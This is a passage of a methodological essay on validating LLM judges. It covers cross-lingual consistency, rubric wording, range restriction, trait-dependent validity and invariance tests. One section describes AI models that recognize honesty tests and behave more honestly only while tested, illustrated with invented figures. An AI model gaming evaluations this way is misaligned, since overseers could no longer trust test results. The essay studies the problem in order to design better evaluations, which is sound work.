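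These checks make it unlikely that the judge produced Grok's ten-point difference between English and Bengali. Zhang and colleagues also read 300 answers from configurations that failed most in English and confirmed the labels. But the checks don't rule out a bias of a few points in particular languages. A bias that small could change which language looks worst for a model such as DeepSeek, which fails only about 3% of the time. A weak correlation between disagreement and τ can't rule out such a bias either, since judges that share a bias agree with one another. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge still has language biases.

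A stronger check would be to have native speakers label several hundred answers in each language, then compare the judge's error rates on safe and unsafe answers across languages. Simulations by Sabadin and colleagues suggest that if the error rate is 10% in most languages, detecting one where it is 20% takes about 200 answers per language, and detecting one where it is 15% takes about 800. These figures apply separately to safe and unsafe answers, and unsafe answers are rare, so the developer would have to deliberately sample more of them.

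### Giving judges the same content in several languages

Scoring translations of the same answers tests the judge more directly. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) did this with five judges and 25 languages. According to the summary in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the average Fleiss' kappa between a judge's verdicts in different languages was about 0.3, and agreement was worse in low-resource languages. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge, with a best kappa of 0.54 on yes-or-no questions and 0.32 on graded ones. Training a judge on more multilingual data didn't reliably help.

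Consistency also depends on what the judge has to decide. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, six judges answered yes-or-no questions about chatbot answers in English and five machine-translated versions. Some answers gave advice or made decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and others responded to requests about violence and crime. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, both for one judge across the six languages and for all six judges within one language:

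| Criterion | Type of content | One judge, across languages | Six judges, within a language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot refuse? | Violence and crime | 0.86 to 0.99 | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| Is the answer safe? | Violence and crime | 0.37 to 0.80 | 0.42 to 0.61 |
| Is the answer safe? | Advice and decisions | 0.09 to 0.58 | −0.04 to −0.01 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | Violence and crime | 0.02 to 0.80 | −0.04 to 0.03 |

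The third row omits GPT-4o-mini's consistency across languages because it gave every answer the same label, which makes alpha undefined. The published figures for French and Farsi advice are identical on all six criteria, probably because of a copying error.

Judges can recognize a refusal in any of these languages. They disagree about whether financial advice is safe even in English, so language isn't the main problem there. Language seems to matter more for violence and crime. Agreement between judges about safety falls from 0.60 in English to 0.42 in Telugu, while raw agreement hardly changes (92% and 90%).

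These figures show that verdicts change, but not in which direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged one answer safe in English but unsafe in Hindi, citing a lack of warnings in the Hindi version, although neither version had any. A developer would need to know whether the judge is usually stricter in Hindi, which requires comparing how often it gives each verdict in the two languages. Machine translation may also have changed some answers enough to justify a different verdict.

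*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) tested judges' language preference separately from their accuracy. Four judges chose the better of two answers in 419 comparisons, each presented in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. Outside English, 10.7 to 14.4% of the choices differed from those made in English, and every judge was most accurate in English. But when the two answers were translations of each other, the judges usually called a tie, and otherwise chose the Chinese answer more often. The judges were therefore less accurate outside English without favoring English answers, so giving Chinese answers a bonus would not correct the loss of accuracy.

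A judge's general ability in a language is a poor guide to how well it judges safety in that language. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compared judges with human labels in four languages and found that the best judge in one was not necessarily the best in another. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test did not predict the results. Developers also can't rely on agreement pooled across languages to choose a judge for a particular one. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a kappa of about 0.64 between GPT-4o and bilingual raters over 12 South Asian languages, but agreement could be much lower in one of them.

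### Stable rankings in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian

Researchers can also generate comparable text in each language instead of translating answers. Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, had six language models write customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from the same specifications. GPT-5-mini then scored 100 dialogues per model in each language. If the judge works the same way in all three languages, and each model is about equally good in all of them, the judge should rank the models in the same order each time.

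Chung and Freienthal report that model rankings for grammar, readability and fluency were stable, with rank correlations of at least 0.70 between the three languages. For coherence, they report correlations near or below zero and conclude that the judge's assessment of whole conversations does not transfer between languages. But their average scores contradict those correlations. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 have the highest coherence scores in every language, and the order of the other models barely changes. Ranking the models by these averages gives correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. The coherence result is not good evidence against the judge until someone explains the discrepancy.

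The rankings did change on another measure, in which the judge had to work out the specifications from the finished dialogue. The change could come from a fault in the judge, but a model may also follow instructions better in one language than another. Chung and Freienthal concede that they can't completely rule out real differences in quality between the dialogues.

Stable rankings across languages don't show that the judge is equally strict in each one. Every model received its lowest grammar score in Estonian. Mixtral, for example, averaged 1.63 in Estonian, 2.32 in Finnish and 2.36 in Hungarian. Either all six models write worse Estonian or the judge grades it more strictly. Estonian speakers did say the dialogues sounded unnatural, but there were no human ratings in Finnish or Hungarian for comparison.

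### The language of the rubric

A company that expands into Korea may translate its rubric as well as collect Korean texts. If the scores then change, either could be responsible. To separate them, the developer can score the same answers under all four combinations. Invented pass rates show what this might reveal:

| | English answers | The same answers in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| English rubric | 80% | 74% |
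| Korean rubric | 77% | 65% |

The gap between the English and Korean services is 15 points. With the English rubric for both, the gap is 6 points, and translating the rubric for the Korean answers adds the other 9. The same translation causes a drop of only 3 points on English answers, so the rubric's effect also depends on the language of the text.

Chung and Freienthal tested the effect of the instruction language alone by translating the judge's prompt into Estonian. The scores changed by less than 0.05, but individual verdicts could still have changed in both directions and canceled out in the average.

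Han and Kim (2026) looked at individual verdicts in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*. They wrote 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations, such as asking about a client's situation before giving advice, and phrased each as a plain requirement, a negated sentence, a condition, and a rule with an exception. The plain and negated versions meant the same thing, as did the conditional and exception versions. Six inexpensive models from three providers applied every version, in Korean and in English, to the same Korean dialogues.

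Judges from different providers agreed with each other less when using the Korean rubric (kappa 0.687) than the English one (0.745). Changing only the rubric's language changed a judge's verdict in 10.8% of cases for plain requirements and in 15.0 to 15.7% for the other three forms. Some of these changes are ordinary variation between runs, since the judges did not always repeat their own verdicts. The problem was worst for negated criteria, where agreement on short test conversations written for the study was 0.51 in Korean and 0.78 in English.

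One Korean criterion was that the counselor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counselor had summarized, but it reversed the criterion and judged that the counselor had violated it. Testing only whether the judge could read Korean dialogues would not have revealed this mistake.

Matching the rubric to the language of the text did not help. On the short conversations, the English rubric gave higher agreement even when the text was Korean. Adding examples to the criteria didn't close the gap. But Han and Kim had no human labels, so they can't say which rubric gave more accurate verdicts. Claude also wrote the criteria and conversations without human review. Their results support the modest precaution of using one rubric for all the texts when comparing languages, with its criteria phrased as plain requirements. If the rubric has to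 be in the local language, the developer should first score the same texts with both versions and have bilingual raters check the verdicts that change.

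## When a score becomes less valid as the trait increases

A judge can treat every population alike and still score part of the range badly. For example, it may reliably tell a poor essay from an average one but hardly distinguish a good essay from an excellent one. Validity is trait-dependent when the score tracks the trait well at some levels and poorly at others. A score that becomes less valid as the trait increases is a particular concern because the best models and the most harmful requests are at the top of their ranges.

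In the usual factor model, x = ν + λθ + ε, the loading λ and the spread of the residual ε are the same for every text. The hypothesis is that one or both of them change with θ:

x = m(θ) + ε, where ε has a standard deviation of σ(θ)

The curve m(θ) gives the expected score at each level of the trait θ, and its slope, λ(θ), is the loading at that level. The score becomes less valid as the trait increases if λ(θ)/σ(θ) falls.

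Suppose the slope is 0.8 and the noise σ is 0.5 among weak texts, a ratio of 1.6. Among strong texts, the ratio falls to 0.4 if the slope drops to 0.2 or if σ rises to 2.0. Either change makes it equally hard to tell two strong texts apart. But if a developer compares two strong models by averaging the scores of thousands of answers, the extra noise largely cancels, while the lower slope still shrinks the difference between the averages to a quarter of what it would be with a slope of 0.8. The developer therefore needs to estimate both the slope and the noise.

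A judge with this fault can still pass an invariance test between two dialects, because equally good texts get the same distribution of scores in both, even if those scores are a poor measure of quality at the top of the range.

### Range restriction

Correlations are a poor way to look for trait-dependent validity because they also fall when a group of texts is narrow. Psychometricians call this range restriction. Take a trait with a standard normal distribution and two scores, both with an error standard deviation of 0.5. The sound score has a slope of 0.8 throughout. The faulty one has a slope of 0.8 below the mean and 0.2 above it. Their correlations with the trait are:

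| Score | All texts | Lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Faulty | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.23 |

The sound score's correlation drops from 0.85 to 0.69 in the upper half, although the measurement hasn't changed. The trait has a standard deviation of 1 across all texts but only 0.6 within either half, while the error stays at 0.5, so the trait accounts for a smaller share of the variation in scores. A developer who validated the judge on a mixed sample and then checked it on strong texts could easily mistake this drop for a fault in the judge.

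A correlation as low as 0.23 doesn't by itself show that a score is faulty, because the sound score would have the same correlation in a group of very similar texts, with a trait standard deviation of 0.15. Comparing the slopes at different trait levels distinguishes the two scores. Regressing the score on the trait gives a slope of 0.8 in both halves for the sound score, but 0.8 in the lower half and 0.2 in the upper half for the faulty one. Narrowing the group makes the slope estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

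*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* shows how much the range of answer quality can affect a reliability estimate. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. The answers had been constructed to contain some points and omit others, so the correct verdicts were known, and the judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. A simulation then kept that error rate and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20, a version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items, rose from 0.01 for the narrowest set of answers to 0.68 for the widest. In another comparison, a judge with a 20% error rate had almost the same KR-20 as one with a 10% error rate (0.457 and 0.451) because the answers it graded were more varied.

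Low reliability among strong answers is therefore weak evidence that a judge gets worse as answers get stronger. The paper similarly objects to the rule that a judge's marginal reliability should be at least 0.70, since marginal reliability also depends on the spread of the texts.

The same judge's error rates suggest that validity can also improve as the trait rises. The judge credited answers with 10.4% of the points they had left out, but missed only 0.1% of the points they had made. An answer that makes two of the ten points gives the judge eight chances to award a false credit, while an answer that makes nine gives it one. If the errors were independent and occurred at those rates in every answer, the standard deviation of the error in the total score would be about 0.9 points for the first answer and 0.3 for the second. A developer should therefore test whether validity rises or falls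 with the trait.

### Why the grouping variable matters

The simplest test is to sort texts into low and high groups on the trait, fit the factor model to both, and compare the loadings. This tests metric invariance, with levels of quality as the groups. For a reward model that returns a single number, the developer can regress the score on expert ratings within each group.

The test works because of a result about selection. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement invariance, factor analysis and factorial invariance*, considers what happens when someone picks a subgroup from a population using some variable, such as age. If the scores depend on that variable only through the trait, then

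f(x | θ) in the subgroup = f(x | θ) in the whole population

This holds however the selection works. For the factor model, Meredith also requires that, at every value of the selection variable, the residuals average zero, are uncorrelated with the trait and with one another, and have the same variances. Every subgroup then has the same loadings, intercepts and residual variances, and only the distribution of the trait differs.

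In the earlier example of a judge with loadings of 0.9 for accuracy and 0.8 for completeness, the covariance between the two criteria is 0.72 among all texts. Within the upper or lower half it falls to 0.26, because the variance of θ falls from 1 to 0.36, but the loadings stay the same. Range restriction alone can't make a loading differ between low-trait and high-trait groups, so if one does differ, either the slope changes or the selection has affected the residuals. The developer has to compare unstandardized loadings, because standardized ones are correlations, which fall when a group covers a narrower range of θ.

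The second explanation is why developers should never group texts by the judge's own score. Some texts score high because they are good and others because the judge overrated them, so grouping by score partly selects for the judge's errors. Meredith's conditions rule out grouping by any function of the scores. Such grouping can produce exactly the pattern the developer is testing for, in which the score seems less valid as the trait increases. If the developer puts the top 10% of texts by the sound score into one group and the rest into another, the slope is 0.34 in the top group and 0.72 in the other, although the true slope is 0.8 everywhere.

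Splitting texts by their total score also distorts the relations between criteria. Among texts with a total of 8 on two five-point criteria, a text with a 5 on one must have a 3 on the other, so the criteria have a perfect negative correlation for any judge. *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, a study of children's abilities, avoids this problem by dividing the children by their results on one test and leaving that test out of the analysis.

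A developer can do better by grouping texts by ratings from experts who haven't seen the judge's scores. The ratings don't have to be perfect. If their errors are equally large at every level, they shrink the slopes in both groups by about the same proportion. But if the experts are less accurate with strong texts, a sound judge will appear to get worse with those texts. Using a second AI judge instead of experts is risky because AI judges often share errors. When they do, grouping by the second judge's scores partly selects on the first judge's errors too.

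Equal loadings in two broad groups don't show that a score is equally valid across the whole range of the trait. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant between the sexes but not between age groups within each sex. Similarly, a judge could have the same average slope in both halves of the range and still fail to measure the trait in the top 1% of texts.

When a judge's scores rise less with quality among strong texts than among weak ones, the result can look like non-uniform DIF, just as severity that varies with quality can look like bias against a group. If group A's texts are mostly weak and group B's mostly strong, the loadings will be lower in B. The remedy for both problems is to compare the groups within the same range of expert ratings.

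### Models in which the loading can change

Psychologists have studied a similar question about intelligence since 1927, when Charles Spearman proposed that scores on different mental tests are less closely related among people of high general ability than among people of low ability. This is now called Spearman's law of diminishing returns. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* cites a study that divided 10,535 Irish schoolchildren by their scores in verbal reasoning. A single component explained 43.6% of the variance in seven other tests among low scorers and 36.2% among high scorers. We would expect this difference if the loadings fall as ability rises, but explained variance also depends on how much ability varies within each half.

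Newer methods don't divide the sample. A nonlinear factor model adds a squared term:

x = ν + λθ + qθ² + ε

The slope at any level is λ + 2qθ, so a negative q means that the score responds less to the trait as the trait rises. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, fitted such a model to data on 17,979 US children. The children took tests of mathematics, reading, science, working memory and cognitive flexibility up to seven times between kindergarten and fifth grade. Of 34 estimates of q, 26 were negative, six did not differ significantly from zero, and two were positive. In fourth-grade mathematics, λ was 0.838 and q was −0.128. Ignoring the model's other terms, the slope is about 1.09 for a child one standard deviation below average in general ability and 0.58 for a child one standard deviation above.

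The method has practical drawbacks. For this kind of model, the software reports no absolute measures of fit, such as the CFI, so Bardach and colleagues first checked the fit of a version without the squared terms. They also cite a power analysis in which the minimum sample for detecting such an effect was 1,450. A judge can score that many texts cheaply, but the sample also has to include enough strong texts.

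A more serious drawback is that fitting a statistical model without an outside measure of θ requires an assumption about how θ is distributed, usually that it is normal. If a developer samples answers from several good AI models and a few bad ones, that mix alone will skew the scores, and the skew may show up in the analysis as a curved relationship between θ and the score.

A moderated factor model can use an outside measure, Z, such as an expert rating. *Testing measurement and structural invariance in latent mediation models* sets out the equations, in which every part of the measurement can change with Z:

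- Intercept: ν = ν₀ + ν₁Z
- Loading: λ = λ₀ + λ₁Z
- Residual variance: σ² = exp(s₀ + s₁Z)

The exponential keeps the variance above zero. A negative λ₁ means the loading falls as Z rises, and a positive s₁ means the scores become noisier. If λ₀ is 0.5 and λ₁ is −0.2, the loading is 0.7 for texts one unit below average on Z and 0.3 for texts one unit above. *Observing the World Through Your Own Lenses* recommends this approach when the grouping variable is continuous, because splitting it into categories discards the differences within each category.

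s₁ may be positive because the judge is noisier with strong texts, or because strong texts really differ more in the qualities that only one criterion covers. For example, some excellent essays are plain and others ornate, so their style scores could vary more at the same overall quality. Meredith shows that group differences in residual variance can't distinguish biased measurement from a natural difference of this kind. Scoring each text several times would show how much of the spread is random variation between calls.

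### False alarms from the scale and the sample

Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, tested whether moderated factor analysis can identify a real fall in loadings. They simulated results on four mental tests in several ways, only one of which included a real effect. The table shows how much the loadings and residuals appeared to change as general ability rose, averaged over the four tests. The loadings are on two narrower abilities, not on general ability.

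| Simulated data | Real effect? | Change in loadings | Change in residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loadings fall and residuals grow with ability | Yes | −0.026 | +0.034 |
| Low end of the scale stretched, high end compressed | No | −0.033 | −0.105 |
| High scorers removed | No | −0.074 | −0.027 |
| High scorers removed, then scores normalized | No | −0.056 | +0.048 |

The loadings appear to fall in every dataset. In the second and third, the residuals shrink instead of growing, which helps to identify the fall as a false alarm. But in the last dataset, where the researchers converted the skewed scores to a normal distribution, the loadings fall and the residuals grow, as they do when the effect is real, and both changes are larger. Korneev and colleagues doubt that classical methods can distinguish this case from a real effect, and suggest that item response models may do better.

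They also analyzed the results of more than 11,000 military recruits. With simple total scores, loadings and residuals both appeared to fall as ability increased, but after normalization most of the effects were much weaker.

Some of these false alarms probably come from the choice of moderator. Korneev and colleagues measured general ability by combining the same four test scores they were analyzing, and they used a similar combination to remove the high scorers. Meredith's result is a reason to avoid both. Using an expert rating as the moderator would avoid that mistake, but a rubric whose top category covers everything from good to superb would still flatten the slope. Adding categories may fix that, but not if the judge can't tell good texts from superb ones.

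Low-scoring texts can also make high-scoring ones look badly measured. *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* simulated test scores with and without a disturbance factor, and found the pattern Spearman described only with it. Something similar could happen in a judge's data if some answers break off mid-sentence, because all their criterion scores would drop together and strengthen the correlations among weak texts. The developer should remove such answers and repeat the analysis before concluding that the judge fails with strong texts.

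Building texts with known levels of the trait avoids many of these problems. A developer can take answers at several levels of quality, make a copy of each with one factual error added, and check how much the judge's score drops at each level. If the same kind of error lowers the score by 0.8 points in a mediocre answer and 0.2 in an excellent one, the judge is less sensitive at the top of the quality range. The errors must be equally serious at every level, and subject experts should verify that they are.

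### Judges grading work beyond their own ability

A judge that can't solve a problem may have to rely on whether an answer looks right. Wrong answers from a weak model often look wrong, but those from a strong model may be fluent, well organized and mistaken in only one step. The judge would then become less accurate as the work it grades gets better. The main objection is that checking can be much easier than solving. A judge that can run a program's tests doesn't need to be able to write the program. The argument that accuracy falls is strongest for work that can't be checked quickly, such as long research reports.

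Some data suggest that scores become less valid as the trait increases. Li's evaluators of web tasks accepted the strongest agent's failures more often than other agents' failures, but the effect was clear for fewer than half of the evaluators, and they may have just liked that agent's style. Some judges in Sunkavalli's study also fit the pattern. They were harsher with better essays, so their scores rose too little with quality, but this happened on only two of the four English prompts.

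*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents, which search for evidence and write long reports. Its benchmark has 472 pairs, each consisting of an agent's original work and a copy with one deliberate fault in the reasoning, the use of tools or the final report. Two annotators checked that the fault was present in the copy and absent from the original. A judge succeeded if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The best success rates among 14 judges were:

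| Type of fault | Best judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Use of tools | GPT-5.3-codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | GPT-5.3-codex | 47.5% |

These rates count a tie as a failure, so they don't show that the judges did worse than a coin toss. A judge that gives both versions a 4 has missed the fault but hasn't preferred the faulty version. Qwen3-32B's success rate of 0% on reasoning probably reflects many ties. Low sensitivity to a known fault is still a serious weakness in a judge that is supposed to supervise such agents.

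The results are weaker evidence that the judges' own ability is the limit. The main results are grouped by type of fault rather than by quality of work, so they can't show whether sensitivity falls as the work improves. More capable judges also weren't consistently better. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 19.3% of the reasoning faults, less than half the rate of GPT-OSS-120B, but on 53.0% of the tool faults, about twice that model's rate.

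To test this directly, a developer would have the judge solve a set of problems and group them by how often it succeeded. Experts would then label answers to the problems in each group as right or wrong, and the developer would compare the judge's error rates across the groups. The developer could adapt the method in Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, which combines a small set of human labels with a much larger set of judge labels to estimate a judge's true and false positive rates separately for different parts of the data. Shen and colleagues divide the data by the judge's confidence, which suits their aim of estimating a model's overall failure rate. For this test, the developer should divide it by problem difficulty instead, since confidence is part of the judge's output.

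The hardest problems need the most human labels. If a judge catches 30 of 40 wrong answers to these problems, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%. That range is too wide to distinguish a judge whose detection rate stays high from one that misses a third of the errors.

### User approval as a measure of benefit

Developers can use approval, such as a thumbs-up or a return visit, as a sign that a chatbot has helped someone. This may be reasonable for most people, but someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot may approve of replies that deepen the dependence, and someone with a delusion may approve of replies that confirm it. Approval would then be a worse measure of benefit the more prone a user is to either problem, and for the most prone users, higher approval could indicate less benefit.

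Approval is supposed to measure benefit, but its loading on benefit depends on a different trait, the user's proneness. In the moderated factor model, proneness is Z, and the hypothesis is that λ₁ is negative.

Overall figures could easily hide such a reversal. Suppose approval rises by 0.8 per unit of benefit for 95% of users and falls by 0.4 for the other 5%. If the two groups have the same average approval and the same distribution of benefit, the slope across all users is 0.74, only slightly below the majority's 0.8. A developer who trained a chatbot on this signal would make it better for most users but worse for the 5% at greatest risk.

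This case rests on argument rather than data. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* makes a related argument using a hypothetical platform that is judged by user engagement and learns to promote polarizing content. The example illustrates how what users approve of can differ from what benefits them, but it doesn't show that this gap is larger for some users than for others.

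*The Effect of Psychological Distress on Measurement Invariance* offers an indirect precedent. It found that a wellbeing questionnaire had unequal loadings across the groups compared, and so did not test the intercepts. People's reports about their own wellbeing can therefore mean different things in different groups. But a questionnaire about life in general is very different from a rating of a chatbot's reply, and unequal loadings don't show that the relation between score and trait weakens or reverses among the most vulnerable people.

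To test the hypothesis, a developer could measure users' proneness before they start using the chatbot and their benefit some months later. The later measure shouldn't depend only on users' own opinions, because the same dependence or delusion could distort those too. Interviews by clinicians who don't know how the users rated the chatbot would be a better reference. The study would also need to recruit many people at high risk, since a group that makes up 5% of users would contribute only about 50 people to a random sample of 1,000.

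### Honesty tests that a model can recognize

A test of honesty relies on a model behaving in the test as it does elsewhere. Emissions tests relied on a similar assumption about cars, but the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when a test was under way and changed the car's performance until it ended. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* compares AI evaluation to that scandal and reports direct evidence that frontier models can become aware that they are being evaluated and detect the evaluation's purpose. It adds that a model could adapt to test conditions without any developer intending it.

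Two traits are involved, dishonesty and the ability to recognize a test. Invented figures show how they could combine:

| Model | Lies outside tests | Tests it recognizes | Lies in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| B | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 75% | 10% |

Models A and B can't recognize tests, so the honesty test measures them correctly. Model C behaves honestly whenever it recognizes a test, so it scores as the most honest of the three, although it lies twice as often as A in ordinary use.

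Passing an honesty test becomes weaker evidence of honesty as dishonest models get better at recognizing the test. Suppose honest models pass 95% of the time. If dishonest models pass 20% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is honest by 4.75. If dishonest models learn to recognize the test and also pass 95% of the time, a pass provides no information about honesty. Results from weaker models therefore can't establish that the test will work on stronger ones.

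The evidence supports only part of this argument. A model that recognizes a test can behave differently, but this doesn't show that it does, or that more dishonest models do so more often. The essay discusses policy and reports the finding about awareness, but presents no data of its own. To test the remaining steps, a developer could give models of different ability the same questions in two forms, one that looks like an evaluation and one that looks much like ordinary use. If the gap in honesty between the two forms grows with ability, the form that looks like an evaluation is becoming less valid. A gap of zero would be reassuring only if the models couldn't tell that the other form was also a test.

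### Missing examples and shared distortions

Before deployment, a developer may have no texts, users or models at the high end of the trait. The sound score and the faulty score in the earlier example behave identically below the mean, so no analysis of texts from that range could tell them apart. Extending a fitted line or curve to higher trait levels assumes, without testing it, that the same relationship continues there.

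A developer can get some warning by testing a weaker judge on work that is too hard for it to judge but that human experts can still judge. If the weaker judge's slope falls sharply on that work, the stronger judge may have the same problem at a higher level of the trait. But the experiment can't show where the decline would begin or prove that it will happen.

A second limit applies even with plenty of high-trait examples. Suppose a judge's loadings for accuracy, completeness, clarity and style are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for texts below average, and all four fall to a quarter of those values for texts above average. If the developer fits a factor model to the two groups, equal loadings will fit perfectly, because the analysis gives the upper group a trait variance one-sixteenth as large as the lower group's. The judge passes the test at every level, and the developer concludes that the strong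 texts are all much alike. Range restriction would produce the same result.

Factor analysis of the criteria can detect a loss of validity only if it affects some criteria more than others. This is a particular weakness with AI judges, because a strong halo effect makes all the criteria rise and fall together. In the other two cases, the indicators also agree with one another. A model that recognizes an honesty test can answer every question in it well, and a user with a delusion may give a chatbot high ratings, return every day and report feeling better. The developer therefore needs evidence of a kind the trait can't distort in the same way, such as records of what the model did in ordinary use or a clinician's assessment of the user.

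## How invariance tests give the wrong answer

An invariance test can pass a judge whose scores mean different things in two groups, and it can reject a judge that treats both groups alike. A false pass is usually more dangerous, because developers have little reason to investigate a judge that passed.

### A bias that looks exactly like a real difference

Take the judge from the factor analysis example, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and intercepts of 3.8. Groups A and B write equally good answers, but the judge lowers every score it gives to B by half the criterion's loading. The table compares this with a fair judge and a group whose answers really are half a unit worse:

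| Criterion | Group A's mean | B's mean: equal answers, biased judge | B's mean: worse answers, fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.80 | 3.80 − 0.45 = 3.35 | 3.80 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 3.35 |
| Completeness | 3.80 | 3.80 − 0.40 = 3.40 | 3.80 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.40 |
| Clarity | 3.80 | 3.80 − 0.35 = 3.45 | 3.80 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 3.45 |
| Style | 3.80 | 3.80 − 0.30 = 3.50 | 3.80 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 3.50 |

The means match because the two explanations are the same equation:

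x = (ν − 0.5λ) + λθ + ε = ν + λ(θ − 0.5) + ε

Subtracting a constant doesn't change variances or covariances either, so the biased judge passes at all four levels of invariance. The software then estimates B's average quality at −0.5. More texts can't help, because both explanations fit any set of scores equally well. Different anchor items can't help either, because the bias affects every item. Item response models have the same problem, because raising every threshold by half a unit of θ has the same effect as lowering θ by half a unit.

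The deductions don't have to match the loadings exactly. If the judge takes 0.375 points off every criterion, a trait difference of −0.49 reproduces B's averages to within about 0.08 points. With 100 texts per group and a residual variance of 0.25, the scalar test would usually miss discrepancies that small. A halo effect makes such broad penalties more likely.

The only sign of bias in the output is that B scores lower on every criterion while the model fits well, but a real difference would produce the same pattern. The developer therefore needs a reference measure, such as expert ratings or matched texts. The sample can be fairly small. If the judge's average scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 among texts that experts rate equally, about 70 texts per group give an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.375 points.

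Expert ratings can also cause a false alarm. Suppose B's answers really are half a unit worse, the judge is fair, and 80% of the variance in the experts' ratings reflects quality. Among answers with the same expert rating, B's are still 0.1 units worse on average, because the ratings contain error. The judge will score them 0.075 points lower, which looks like a small bias. A second, independent set of ratings lets the developer estimate the error and correct for it, but not for a prejudice the experts share.

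The judge's written reasons provide weaker evidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that a new version of a judge may give different scores because it assesses the texts differently or because it attaches a different number to the same assessment. Among items whose score moved by at least one point, the assessment stayed the same in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. A developer could make the same comparison between two dialect versions of an answer. If the judge cites the same defects in both but scores one lower, it is probably applying a stricter standard to that version. But the stated reasons may not have determined the score.

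### A judge that ignores the construct

Invariance tests can show that a judge measures the same thing in both groups, but not what that thing is. If a judge scores formality on every criterion, its loadings can be high and its intercepts equal across groups, so it passes even though θ represents formality rather than the intended construct. This is harder to catch than a judge that gives every text a 7. That judge also treats all groups alike, but factor analysis would expose it because its scores never vary.

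In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues test two properties separately. Stability, S, is the probability that a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that leaves the construct unchanged. Sensitivity, R, is the probability that it changes its verdict after an edit that alters the construct. They prove that neither limits the other, because a judge can have any combination of S and R values between 0 and 1. Their proof uses a hypothetical judge that keeps its verdict with probability S after the first kind of edit and changes it with probability R after the second.

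That judge is artificial, since it has to know which kind of edit produced the text. The proof therefore shows only that such a judge is possible, and doesn't establish how the two properties are related in real judges. A constant judge is a simpler illustration of the practical point, with an S of 1 and an R of 0. A judge that reversed its verdict after every edit would have an S of 0 and an R of 1. Both judges are useless, and averaging the two figures would give each of them 0.5.

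In the experiment, seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Construct-changing edits either widened a claim's scope, for example from "some" to "all", or made it firmer, for example by removing "may". Harmless edits changed the format, the register or the order of clauses. One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them and a third judged the claims. Three people, who didn't know which sentence was the original, decided whether each edit made the claim exceed its evidence. After this check, 246 construct-changing edits and 96 harmless ones remained.

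A judge can buy sensitivity by changing its verdict at the slightest provocation, so Chen and colleagues collected graded scores and set each judge's cutoff to keep S at 0.90 or above:

| Judge | Verdict kept after harmless edits | Verdict changed after wider scope | Verdict changed after firmer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 62.9% | 50.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 90.6% | 47.4% | 42.3% |
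| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 47.4% | 34.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 95.8% | 40.5% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6% | 36.2% | 14.0% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 97.9% | 23.9% | 10.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.5% | 9.2% |

Llama 4 Scout tied for the most stable judge and was the least sensitive. All seven judges were more sensitive to scope than to firmness, by an average of 12 percentage points (interval 5 to 19). They most often missed the removal of a hedge, changing their verdict only 21% of the time.

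The ranking of individual judges is less certain, because some gave such coarse scores that few cutoffs were possible. GLM-4.7 Flash had only two usable cutoffs. The stability figures may also be too high, because Chen and colleagues left out edits that lengthened a sentence, and length is known to sway judges. They excluded those edits because the annotators could not agree on whether they were harmless.

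The study is also narrow. Chen and colleagues describe four domains but don't name them or report results for each, and all the texts are in English. They state in the abstract that asking for accuracy affects scope and firmness in opposite directions, but they list the experiment behind that claim as not run. They also did not test whether combining several judges improves sensitivity. The results are good evidence that stable judges can miss changes in this one construct, but they don't show how common the problem is for helpfulness or harm.

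Making a judge more stable can make it less sensitive. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) had judges compare answers that contained up to five required elements. When two answers had the same elements in different words, Qwen2.5 32B still preferred one of them 26% of the time. Instructing it more strictly to call ties cut this to zero. But it then chose an answer with one extra element only 50% of the time, down from 94%, and called the rest ties. It still chose correctly every time when the difference was five elements. A developer who tightens a prompt until a dialect gap disappears should check that the judge still detects small differences in quality.

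Usami and colleagues also gave judges pairs that offered no basis for a preference, such as two empty or identical answers. Llama 3.1 8B still chose one answer over the other 67% of the time. This check costs almost nothing to run. The study covered only three open-weight models and used synthetic answers.

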